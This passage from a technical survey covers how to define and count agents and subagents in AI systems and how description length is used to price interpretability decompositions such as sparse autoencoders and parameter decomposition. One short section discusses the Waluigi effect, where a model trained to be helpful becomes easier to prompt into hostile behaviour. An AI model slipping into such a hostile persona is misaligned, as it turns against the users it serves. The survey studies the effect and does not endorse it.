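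The choice of candidates also matters. If the devices include every possible computer program, some of them will contain a general planner that takes a goal and works out the best action. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding the planner's code to the description, and the length of that code limits how much evidence for agency any behaviour can provide. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for computing time as well as length, which weakens this limit.

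### A causal definition of agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make two objections to tests that classify a system as an agent if assuming a goal shortens the description of its behaviour. The first is that a system may have too few possible behaviours for a goal to shorten the description. A single choice between left and right, for example, takes only one bit to state. The second is that such tests depend only on what a system actually does, so they could classify a rock as an agent trying to stop the water in a pipe just because it happens to be exactly the right size to block it.

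"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. The definition also works for very simple choices, because even a system with two options can switch between them.

The main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will choose left once it has had time to learn this. The mouse will also switch if the cheese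 stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides opposite to the way it chooses.

Experiments like this can also distinguish what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. The mouse cares about its position only because that affects whether it gets the cheese. If that stopped being true, the mouse would no longer adapt to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues use such tests to label some variables as decisions and others as utilities, which are the things an agent values for their own sake. They then link each decision to the utilities it serves and count each connected group as one agent.

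Kenton and colleagues' method gives a definite number of agents only for a chosen set of variables. In the actor-critic design, common in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, so the method counts two agents. If the researcher leaves out the critic's variables, the same system has one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions and regard the second as a less detailed version of the first.

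The method can also count two agents as one. When a human and a robot share one utility, it puts all their decisions in a single group. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error that future work should correct. The method also can't distinguish one agent with two unrelated goals from two agents with one goal each, so Kenton and colleagues assume that decisions made independently belong to separate agents.

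The number of agents also depends on what we include in the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues generally count a reinforcement-learning system as an agent only together with its training, because the finished policy is fixed.

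### One system, many agent readings

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs an observer could consistently attribute to a system. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. An attribution consists of an imagined environment, which represents the system's beliefs, and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of success in that environment.

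Every system has at least one permissible attribution. For example, if an attribution makes success impossible whatever the system does, all behaviours are equally good. A deterministic system, which always responds in the same way to the same inputs, also has an attribution that makes its behaviour the only optimal one. In this attribution, the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. A rock could thus count as an agent that believes it must stay where it is. There are usually many other attributions, which can differ greatly from one another.

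In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the same researchers question whether behaviour can separate agents from other systems in the way that Orseau and colleagues proposed. The Bayesian comparison can still be useful, because an observer can consider some goals much less likely than others, but the paper's result means that the answer depends on those judgements. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which permissible attributions are better, and suspect that accounting for a system's limited memory and reasoning would help.

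### The smallest committee

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, gives a way to calculate a minimum number of subagents for systems with incomplete preferences, which will not trade some pairs of options in either direction. Suppose someone likes pepperoni and mushrooms on pizza and prefers having both to having just one, but won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. This differs from indifference because an indifferent person would accept either swap.

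No single utility function describes this behaviour, because it would have to rank one pizza above the other or rank them equally. A committee of two can reproduce it if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change that would make that member worse off.

| Pizza | Utility to the pepperoni member | Utility to the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
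| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a committee chooses pizza toppings, and any member can veto a change. The committee accepts any change from a plain pizza and any change to one with both pepperoni and mushroom, but one member vetoes switching from pepperoni to mushroom and another vetoes switching back. Wentworth shows that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in this example.

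The order dimension can be lower than the number of things the system seems to want. Suppose olives are added as a third topping and the menu has only five pizzas: plain, one for each topping, and one with all three. The system won't swap one single-topping pizza for another. Two members are still enough if the first gives pepperoni, mushroom and olives utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and the second gives them 3, 2 and 1, because every swap then makes one member worse off. Pepperoni or olives could equally well take mushroom's place in the middle, so the preferences determine the size of the committee but not what its members want.

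If the menu also includes the three pizzas with two toppings, and the system accepts a change only when it keeps all the current toppings, the order dimension rises to three. The system won't swap pepperoni alone for mushrooms and olives, so some member must prefer pepperoni alone. Likewise, some member must prefer mushrooms alone to pepperoni and olives, and some member must prefer olives alone to pepperoni and mushrooms. These must be three different members. A member who preferred pepperoni alone to mushrooms and olives would also prefer it to mushrooms alone, while one who preferred mushrooms alone to pepperoni and olives would prefer mushrooms alone to pepperoni alone.

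The order dimension is the minimum number of committee members, and there is no maximum. For example, a third member who prefers more toppings to fewer could join the first committee without changing any of its decisions. With infinitely many options, even the minimum can be infinite.

In some systems, the committee's members are actual parts of the system. In a financial market, for example, the traders are the subagents. The market generally has no single utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is divided among the traders, which depends on past trades. Wentworth also suggests that human behaviour may resemble the decisions of a committee. But the argument shows only that some committee would make the same choices as the system, not that the system contains separate parts with different preferences. It also covers only deterministic preferences, and Wentworth left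 the extension to uncertain outcomes as an open problem.

### Subagents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text. An agent counts as favouring an outcome if it gives that outcome a high probability, and its utility from the outcome is the logarithm of that probability. They chose the logarithm because language models are trained to maximize the log-probability of text.

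To combine several subagents into one agent, they multiply the probabilities, each raised to the power of that subagent's weight:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β add up to 1, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1 as well. This is called logarithmic pooling because it amounts to averaging the logarithms. A subagent with any positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero.

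Suppose a model gives three words the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This distribution is the equal-weight geometric pool of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and roughly (0.39, 0.42, 0.19). For the first word, the square root of 0.6 × 0.39 is about 0.48, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling. The same distribution is also the pool of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and roughly (0.60, 0.21, 0.19). Almost any distribution can be the first member of the pair. The second member is then the square of each of the model's probabilities divided by the first member's probability for that word, rescaled so that the results sum to 1.

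Pooling alone puts no limit on the number of subagents. Lee and colleagues proved that any distribution without zeros can be written as the pool of any number of different subagents, for any weights that give at least two of them some influence. They also proved that researchers can fix some of the subagents in advance and still add others that make the pool equal the distribution.

### When every member gains

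Lee and colleagues add a condition that each subagent should be at least as well off in the group as it would be alone. They measure this with the welfare gap:

gapᵢ = Σ P(o) ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) ln Pᵢ(o)

The first sum is the subagent's average utility when the group's distribution decides the outcome, and the second is its average utility when its own distribution does. The group meets the condition if no gap is negative, and meets the stricter version if every gap is positive.

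The pair (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.39, 0.42, 0.19) fails because both members would be better off alone. In the group, the first member's average utility falls by 0.110, from −0.950 to −1.060, and the second member's falls by 0.019, from −1.045 to −1.064.

No set of different subagents meets the condition for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whatever their number or weights. One can check this by scoring each distribution (a, b, c) as 0.168 ln a − 0.052 ln b − 0.116 ln c. The coefficients add up to zero, so rescaling doesn't change the score, and a pool's score is the weighted average of its members' scores. The distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) scores 0.133. Every other distribution that would gain or break even by joining it scores less, so no average of such members can reach 0.133. Under this condition, the model counts as a single agent, apart from exact copies of itself.

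Two different subagents cannot both gain when there are only two outcomes. A subagent gains only if the group gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the subagent does. If one subagent gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8, their equal-weight pool gives it 0.71, so the first gains and the second loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

Simple averaging of probabilities doesn't work either, no matter how many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues proved that under averaging, no subagent can gain unless another loses. They compare averaging to picking one subagent at random and letting it decide, which can leave the others much worse off.

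With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every subagent. One construction uses subagents that share a favourite but have different second choices. For example, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) pool to about (0.94, 0.03, 0.03). The expected log-probability that each subagent assigns to the outcome is about 0.040 higher under the pool than under its own distribution. Each gives the other's second choice a very low probability, so the shared favourite becomes more likely in the pool. Other sets of subagents are so incompatible that no weights would make them all better off.

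### Copies and near-copies

Replacing a subagent with several identical copies that split its weight changes neither the pool nor any subagent's gap. The weaker condition therefore sets no upper limit on the number of subagents, unless identical copies count as one.

Lee and colleagues also consider subagents that are all slightly altered versions of the whole group. The alterations have to cancel out in the pool, so to a first approximation their effects on welfare cancel too, and if some subagents gain, others must lose. Lee and colleagues conclude that trivial duplication can't produce a group in which everyone gains.

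The theorem has an exception when none of the alterations is correlated with the logarithm of the group's probabilities. The exception matters for a pool of about (0.94, 0.03, 0.03). Raising the second probability by 10 per cent, dividing the third by 1.1 and rescaling gives one subagent, and doing the reverse gives another. Both are almost identical to the group, yet each has a positive gap of about 0.0003.

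The strict condition also permits near-copies of a subagent that already gains. In the example of the shared favourite, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) can be replaced with two subagents, about (0.892, 0.098, 0.010) and (0.907, 0.082, 0.010), that each have half its weight. The pool stays the same, and the new subagents have gaps of about +0.052 and +0.028, so all three subagents now in the pool are different and gain. Lee and colleagues proved that sufficiently small changes always preserve a gain, so repeating this step can produce any number of subagents. The strict condition allows no division of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but any distribution with one valid division has others with more members.

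A subagent can benefit from a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, a person may gain from being on a productive team, but the part of that person that wants to sleep does not. Whether a group benefits all its members can therefore depend on how finely researchers divide them.

### Splitting the outputs or finding a mechanism

All these pools describe a model's output probabilities, and Lee and colleagues say that the subagents need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside the network. Even a division that follows the network's structure is little evidence that the network contains agents. Many networks produce a score for each outcome and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. If the scores are sums of contributions from different parts of the network, the output is a logarithmic pool with one subagent for each part. This follows from the arithmetic,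 so it is also true of a network with random weights.

Training a model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt the model into being hostile. This is called the Waluigi effect, after a villain in Nintendo's games who is the opposite of the hero Luigi. In their account of the effect, Lee and colleagues proved that if training gives a benevolent subagent more weight while the model's outputs stay nearly the same, subagents that oppose it must also gain weight, unless training instead reduces the weight of others that agree with it. This could explain the effect if a network really contains such subagents. But the same outputs can be divided among subagents in many ways, so observing the effect would not show that the network contains these ones.

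Stronger evidence would come from a part of the network that pursues one goal and can be removed without affecting the pursuit of others. Training might produce such parts for several conjectured reasons, one of which is speed. An animal facing a predator may have to fight or flee before it knows how strong the predator is, so preparing both plans at once could save time. A network under similar pressure might develop a separate planner for each plan. Researchers could test this by giving a network the decisive information only at its last layer and checking whether separate planners develop in the earlier ones.

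Other conjectures imply different numbers of subagents. Training may produce several small circuits, each serving one goal, more easily than one large circuit that balances them all, especially if the goals change independently. There would then be roughly one subagent per goal. A model that learns to predict groups of people might simulate each person's aims and use those simulations to choose its own actions, in which case there would be one subagent per simulated person or type of person. Training could also favour parts that check one another, such as an actor and a critic.

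Some researchers doubt that current networks have such a tidy structure. Others hope to find a hierarchy, in which the main subagents would account for perhaps 80 per cent of the variation in a model's choices and their own subagents would account for 80 per cent of the rest. Two levels would together account for 96 per cent, and the number of subagents would depend on how many levels the researcher counted.

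### Evidence from personas

The closest evidence from trained models concerns personas, the characters that a language model can adopt. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) describes a way to extract a persona from a model without further training. The researchers give the model text that fits the persona, record which neurons are active, and use that record to choose which weights to keep. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the result is a mask, a list of which weights stay on. Switching personas means switching masks without changing the weights.

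This is evidence about the weights as well as the outputs, because removing different weights brings out different behaviour. But the researchers choose the personas and need a few hundred examples of each, so the number of masks is the number of personas they decided to look for. The masks can also share weights, and because a network can contain several circuits for the same behaviour, other masks might produce the same persona. A consistent style of speech also doesn't show that the part of the network producing it has goals of its own.

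*Many Are My Names* (2026) examines activations instead, using SAEs to compare a model's default Assistant with characters it has been asked to play. The characters become more distinct from the Assistant across the layers, as the model adds features for being immersed in a role and features specific to each character. The immersed state appears at once in Gemma but develops over several turns of conversation in Llama. These findings fit a single system that modifies a shared starting point better than a set of separate agents, though they come from activations and don't show which weights are responsible.

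## How to put a price on a decomposition

Many of the methods described so far allow several divisions of a network that work equally well but have different numbers of parts. Some researchers choose among these divisions by minimum description length (MDL), the principle that the best description is the one with the fewest bits. The division this selects depends on what the description has to cover and on the code used to write it.

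### Two-part codes

One bit answers one yes-or-no question. Picking an item from a list of eight therefore takes three bits, and picking one from a list of D takes log₂ D. Suppose someone wants to send a colleague every activation of a layer. With a two-part code, the sender transmits a dictionary of directions once, then describes each activation by naming the latents it uses and giving their strengths:

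total bits = bits for the dictionary + bits for all the uses

A larger dictionary costs more to send, but each activation may then need fewer latents.

For the coloured shapes, using nine latents instead of six takes more bits to describe the directions but fewer to describe each picture. Suppose each activation has 768 entries, as in GPT-2 Small, and that each number in a direction takes 8 bits and each strength takes 7, since a strength is never negative and doesn't need a sign bit. One direction then takes 6,144 bits. A picture takes 2 × (7 + log₂ 6) = 19.2 bits with six latents and 7 + log₂ 9 = 10.2 bits with nine.

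| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 36,864 bits | 55,296 bits |
| Each picture | 19.2 bits | 10.2 bits |
| Total for 1,000 pictures | 56,034 bits | 65,466 bits |
| Total for 10,000 pictures | 228,563 bits | 156,995 bits |

The nine-latent account is shorter than the six-latent one only for more than 2,048 pictures, and a better code removes even that advantage. If the colleague knows that every picture has exactly one colour and one shape at a fixed strength, the sender needs only log₂ 3 bits for the colour and log₂ 3 for the shape. The total is 3.17 bits per picture, the same as the log₂ 9 bits needed to pick one of nine latents, so the six-latent account is shorter for any number of pictures.

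### Pricing a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used two-part codes to compare SAEs, and called the SAE with the shortest description an MDL-SAE. They first fix how much error is acceptable, since an SAE could otherwise save bits by being inaccurate. If an activation uses L0 latents from a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, its description length is at most about

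L0 × (B + log₂ D)

They calculated this description length for a published SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and for two extreme alternatives. One alternative sends the 768 raw numbers. The other has a dictionary entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so each activation needs only one latent.

| Description | L0 | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
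| Raw activations | – | – | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible input | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but its own formula gives about 2,006. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming one sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. Adding 7 bits for the strength gives 2,006. The published figure is 7 × 1,999, so the researchers seem to have multiplied by 7 instead of adding it.

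With this correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but its lead over the sparsest possible code shrinks from a factor of ten to 1.4. The one-entry code is also much shorter than the raw activations, which would take 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. Using 8 bits is fairer because activations can be negative. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also favours the SAE because the SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance, while the alternatives are exact.

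The formula gives a fairly loose upper bound because it includes about 302 bits that specify the order of the 65 latents, although their order doesn't matter. Without those bits, the SAE's total falls to roughly 1,102 bits.

### Strokes, dots and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values, all with the same reconstruction error on test images. Rounding each strength to about 5 bits barely changed the error, so they used that precision. They then calculated the description length from how often each latent took each value.

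The narrowest dictionaries had long descriptions because each image used many latents, most of which showed small fragments of digits. In the widest dictionaries, each image used few latents, but naming them took many bits, and the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits.

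Choosing the lowest L0 would have selected the near-copies of whole digits, so description length gave a more useful answer here. The evidence is limited to one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the latents by how they looked. They also had to train the whole range of SAEs before choosing one, because description length was not part of the training loss.

### When splitting saves bits

The same approach gives a rule for feature splitting. Suppose two features, A and B, can each be present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and both latents are active when A and B occur together. A split dictionary has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, and at most one is active at a time.

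If a latent is active with probability p, an efficient code needs on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to state whether it is active. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.1. Two latents then cost 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per input. The cost of three depends on how often the features occur together.

| | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| A and B independent: bits | 0.938 | 0.954 |
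| A and B independent: L0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Together with probability 0.08: bits | 0.938 | 0.685 |
| Together with probability 0.08: L0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so minimizing it always leads to splitting. Minimizing description length leads to splitting only when the features occur together often enough. At these frequencies, that means on more than about 2.5 per cent of inputs, compared with the 1 per cent expected if they were independent.

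The rule depends on coding each latent separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations (neither feature, A alone, B alone and both), so a code that used the statistical dependencies between latents would need the same number of bits for either dictionary, 0.938 if A and B are independent and 0.680 if they usually occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues code latents separately because people need to understand them separately. With thousands of latents, nobody could keep track of every combination. They therefore require the explanation of several latents together to be the sum of their separate explanations, and call this independent additivity.

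They allow one kind of connection, in which a latent can be active only if a more general one is. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. A conventional SAE might have one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which takes 2 × H(0.25) = 1.62 bits to describe. A hierarchical code specifies whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird. This takes H(0.5) + 0.5 × H(0.5) = 1.5 bits. But L0 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because both latents are active for a bird. A sparsity penalty would therefore discourage the hierarchical arrangement, just as it encourages absorption, even though the hierarchical description is shorter.

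In their theorem about atomic features, Peng and colleagues define "description length" as the number of latents in use and don't count the bits needed to name them. They show that any smaller exact dictionary needs at least twice as many latents on some inputs, and counting those bits makes little difference to this result. If there are a million true features and recording each latent's strength takes 7 bits, a smaller dictionary saves bits on those inputs only if it has fewer than about 90 entries.

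### Grouping the pieces of a weight matrix

To group VPD's rank-one subcomponents into components, Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping with the lowest cost, where

cost = Σᵢ sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of token positions that need group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank, taken to be the number of subcomponents in it. A position needs a group if it needs any subcomponent in that group.

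They explain the formula with two imagined recipients. One already has the full list of groups and only needs to be told which of them each token uses, which takes log₂ k bits per group. The other wants to understand a single prediction and has no list, so the sender must supply the matrices themselves, which take more numbers to write down when a group has higher rank. The setting α determines how much weight the length of the second recipient's message gets.

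Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two of them have one subcomponent each. Each of the two is needed at 100 positions, and both are needed at 50 of these. If they are kept separate, they have 200 uses, and each use adds log₂ 10,000 + α to their total. If they are merged, the new group is needed at the 150 positions where either part is needed, and each use adds log₂ 10,000 + 2α. Merging lowers the total from 3,658 to 3,493 when α = 5, but raises it from 4,258 to 4,393 when α = 8.

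More generally, let c be the share of positions needing one subcomponent that also need the other. If the two are needed equally often and k is large, merging pays when

α < [c / (1 − c)] × (log₂ k) / 2

With k = 10,000 and c = 0.5, the limit is about 6.6.

This result requires counting the positions where either part is needed. The paper's appendix instead defines the count in its merging formula as the number of positions where both are needed, which would be 50 in the example. Under that definition, merging two subcomponents that are never needed together would produce a group with no uses and no cost. The definition is probably a mistake, because the published limit on α follows only from the "either" count.

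Bushnaq and colleagues look for a grouping of subcomponents with a low score. They start with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merge two groups, usually choosing one of the lowest-scoring merges, with some randomness to avoid getting stuck. They continue until one group remains, then return to the grouping where further merging stopped lowering the score. The method considers only whether subcomponents are needed at the same token position, so it can miss an attention mechanism whose parts work on different tokens.

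### α as a resolution setting

The value of α largely determines how many components there are. With 10,000 groups, two equally used subcomponents must overlap by the following amounts before merging them saves anything:

| α | Overlap needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 6.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 94% |

If α is zero, the description length counts only the bits needed to name the groups. Putting every subcomponent into one group reduces it to zero, since log₂ 1 = 0, and the count is one. As α grows, merging shortens the description only for subcomponents that are nearly always needed together, and the count approaches the number of subcomponents. Subcomponents needed at exactly the same positions still merge, because that saves a name without adding to the rank any position needs.

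The earlier method APD is based on almost the same description length. Braun and colleagues derived it by comparing two ways to describe a pair of rank-one pieces that are active together. Describing them as separate components takes two names and two values, or 2 log₂ C + 2α bits, where C is the number of components and α is the precision of each value in bits. Describing them as one component takes one name and two values, or log₂ C + 2α bits.

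In this derivation α starts as a number of bits, but Braun and colleagues then treat it as a setting for how finely to decompose the network. When α is zero, the whole network is one component. As α grows without limit, every component should end up with rank one. Their training loss replaces ranks and counts with smoother quantities and gives each its own weight, so the α they used in training no longer corresponds to a number of bits.

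Neither formula identifies the correct α. A researcher could try several values and choose the one whose components are easiest to understand or most alike across random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues tried few values because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. Their groups are therefore weak evidence of how many components the model has.

### Leaving out the cost of the dictionary

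The formulas for MDL-SAEs and for VPD's groups both leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary. The reason in both papers is that the sender transmits it once, while the number of bits needed to use it grows with the amount of data.

This is reasonable for an ordinary SAE. At 8 bits per number, the 25,000 directions of the GPT-2 dictionary take about 154 million bits. Spread over 300 million tokens, that is about half a bit per token, which is negligible compared with 1,405. Over only 100,000 tokens, it would be 1,536 bits per token and more than double the total.

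It is also reasonable for VPD's grouping step, where the subcomponents are already fixed. Every grouping contains the same matrices, so the storage needed differs only in the record of which subcomponent belongs to which group.

Leaving out the dictionary becomes unsafe when it can grow with the data. Suppose an SAE had one latent for each of 300 million training tokens. Naming a latent would take about 28 bits and giving its strength 7 more, so the formula would give 35 bits per token. By that measure, memorizing the data takes one-fortieth as many bits as using the published SAE. The one-entry code's figure of 2,006 is much higher only because that code covers every possible sequence, including those that never occur. When the dictionary is counted, each token adds a direction that takes 6,144 bits, and memorizing takes more bits than sending the raw activations.

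In parameter decomposition, a lookup table with one component per data point would score well for the same reason, but VPD's ablation test is designed to exclude it. Measuring reconstruction error on new text would expose an SAE that had memorized its training data. A scoring method that doesn't count the dictionary therefore needs to be paired with a test that a lookup table would fail.

A training loss can also penalize each dictionary entry. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a loss with three terms: the reconstruction error, the sum of all the strengths, and the sum of each entry's highest strength in the data. The second term discourages using entries, and the third discourages adding them to the dictionary. An entry with a peak strength of 2 adds 2 to the third term whether it is active once or a thousand times,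 and an unused entry adds nothing.

The number of bits needed to store an entry can also depend on how often it is used. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a partial justification for VPD's frequency penalty, whose form they found mainly by trial and error. A rounding error in a subcomponent does harm on every token where that subcomponent is needed, so frequently needed subcomponents have to be stored more precisely. If the harm grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent needed four times as often requires one more bit for each of its numbers.

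### Pricing blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, kept the dictionary's cost in their calculation and also varied the size of the unit. Their dictionaries consist of blocks, each containing b directions that are active or inactive together. With b = 1, a block is an ordinary latent, except that its strength can be negative. The description length of an activation is

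log₂(number of ways to choose k blocks from G) + bits for the strengths + bits for the remaining error + (bits for the dictionary) / N

where N is the number of tokens that share the dictionary. (In an image model, the tokens are patches of the image.)

Blocks save bits because one name covers several directions. Choosing 10 blocks from 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 30 directions individually from 3,000 takes about 239 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error, but they need more strengths, so beyond some size they add more bits than they save.

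Fel and colleagues applied this to DINOv3, an image model. To decide how much error to allow, they made the activations gradually less precise and measured how well the model's features still supported three tasks. Performance on classifying images and outlining objects hardly fell until 20 per cent of the variance was gone, but estimating depth tolerated a loss of only about 10 per cent. With a 20 per cent error, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity they tried. The best block size was between two and four dimensions, and it decreased somewhat as the dictionary grew.

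Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions still used only about three on average, which suggests that the preferred size is not just a result of the code. But this average comes from one image model, and the number varied from block to block.

Changing the unit in this way can greatly reduce the count. In the image model InceptionV1, an SAE had separate latents for curves at different angles, while a single block covered curves at every angle. A circular feature that an SAE could represent with three latents or with 24 can therefore count as one block.

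### Pricing by the length of a proof

Description length measures how compactly a decomposition can be stated, but a short statement may not be useful. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much computation it takes to prove that a model performs well, given an explanation of how it works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this measure can test explanations produced by any method, since a program needs only the explanation and the model's weights to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

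Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. They worked by giving much more attention to larger numbers, then copying the number that received the most. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees, and measured the length of each by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

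| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Divide the model into three paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also simplify how the paths work | 2 million | 70.2% |

One of the three paths determines which numbers receive attention, another copies them, and the third bypasses the attention head. Because the researchers knew how the paths combine, they could draw conclusions about every input from the inputs with at most three different numbers, which made the proof about four million times shorter. The shortest proof in the table also treats sufficiently small numbers as a group instead of checking each one.

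Here, dividing the model into more parts shortened the proof. Proof length includes no separate penalty for each part, so a part is worth adding if it removes more checking than it requires. The guarantee also became weaker as the proofs became shorter, and the method has no rule for weighing one against the other. It therefore gives a range of trade-offs instead of a single best decomposition.

The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. It therefore covers every damaging case, including those that VPD's adversary could miss in its search. Assuming the worst case also makes the guarantee sensitive to how closely the explanation matches the model. For example, some proofs treat the attention pattern as having rank one. Among these, the guarantees were stronger for models whose attention pattern was closer to rank one, even when the proofs were equally long.

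Assuming the worst case is also the main obstacle to using this measure on larger networks. The attention pattern is the product of several matrices, and its largest part is about 620 times the size of the next, so a rank-one description of the product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, a good decomposition could score poorly on this measure because of leftover noise, even if all its parts are right. Replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens might help.

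### Charging for wiring and for understanding

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, proposed a price for a decomposition of a whole model. They draw the model as boxes joined by wires, where each box is a component, and add up three costs:

cost = bits for the wiring + bits for the contents of the boxes + bits for interpreting the boxes

This is nearly the reverse of the MDL-SAE formula. It counts the length of every component's description once and adds nothing for using a component on a particular input. It also requires a certain level of accuracy, so a shorter description can't make up for too large an error.

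The worked example is a model that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Division of the model | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three boxes, with a shared path | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three boxes, with animal and colour separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Dividing the model into three boxes shows which inputs each output doesn't need, so the description can leave out the weights for those connections. Cutting the wire between the animal and colour paths shortens the description a little more.

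Gauderis and colleagues say the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than which description is shorter, but changing those numbers can change which one is shorter. The last division has six more boxes and wires than the undivided model and saves 448 bits of weights. If each box or wire took more than about 75 bits, the undivided model would have the shortest description. Only the ranking of the two three-box divisions doesn't depend on these numbers, because the one with separate paths has fewer wires and fewer weights.

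These totals also leave out how hard the components are to understand. Going from one box to three separate paths saves 352 bits, so it improves the explanation only if the new boxes are at most 352 bits harder to understand in total. Gauderis and colleagues call this condition the parsimony criterion, but they have no way to measure how many bits a person needs to understand a component. They expect the number to depend on what the person already knows and wants to find out.

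They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to components that people tend to find easier to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. They prove that if the code ranks decompositions in the same order as human difficulty, then any division that shortens the description also makes the whole explanation easier to understand. To check that condition, researchers would need to measure how difficult people find different decompositions, which is the measurement the code was meant to replace.

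## Whether a decomposition should be charged for its parts

Choosing the shortest description of a network assumes that having more parts makes a decomposition worse. Someone could deny this, since a network computes the same outputs however people divide it. Others hold that every part counts against a decomposition, or that how much it counts depends on what the decomposition is for. Philosophers have debated similar positions for decades, but mostly about cats, tables and subatomic particles, so applying their arguments to neural networks is an extension they don't make themselves.

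### Parts that add nothing

The case for not penalizing a decomposition for its number of parts is clearest in parameter decomposition. VPD's subcomponents and remainder always add up to the original weight matrix, so accepting that the pieces exist seems to commit us to nothing beyond the matrix itself. Using 200 pieces instead of 100 doesn't make the network larger or change any of its outputs.

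The philosopher David Lewis made a similar argument about ordinary objects. He was defending a version of mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, in which any things have a sum, or fusion. For example, half a trout and half a turkey together make up an object. Smid (2015), in *The Ontological Parsimony of Mereology*, illustrates the usual complaint with Tom the cat and Jerry the mouse. Someone who believed in two things must now believe in a third, their sum, which also seems to be a new kind of thing because it is partly cat and partly mouse.

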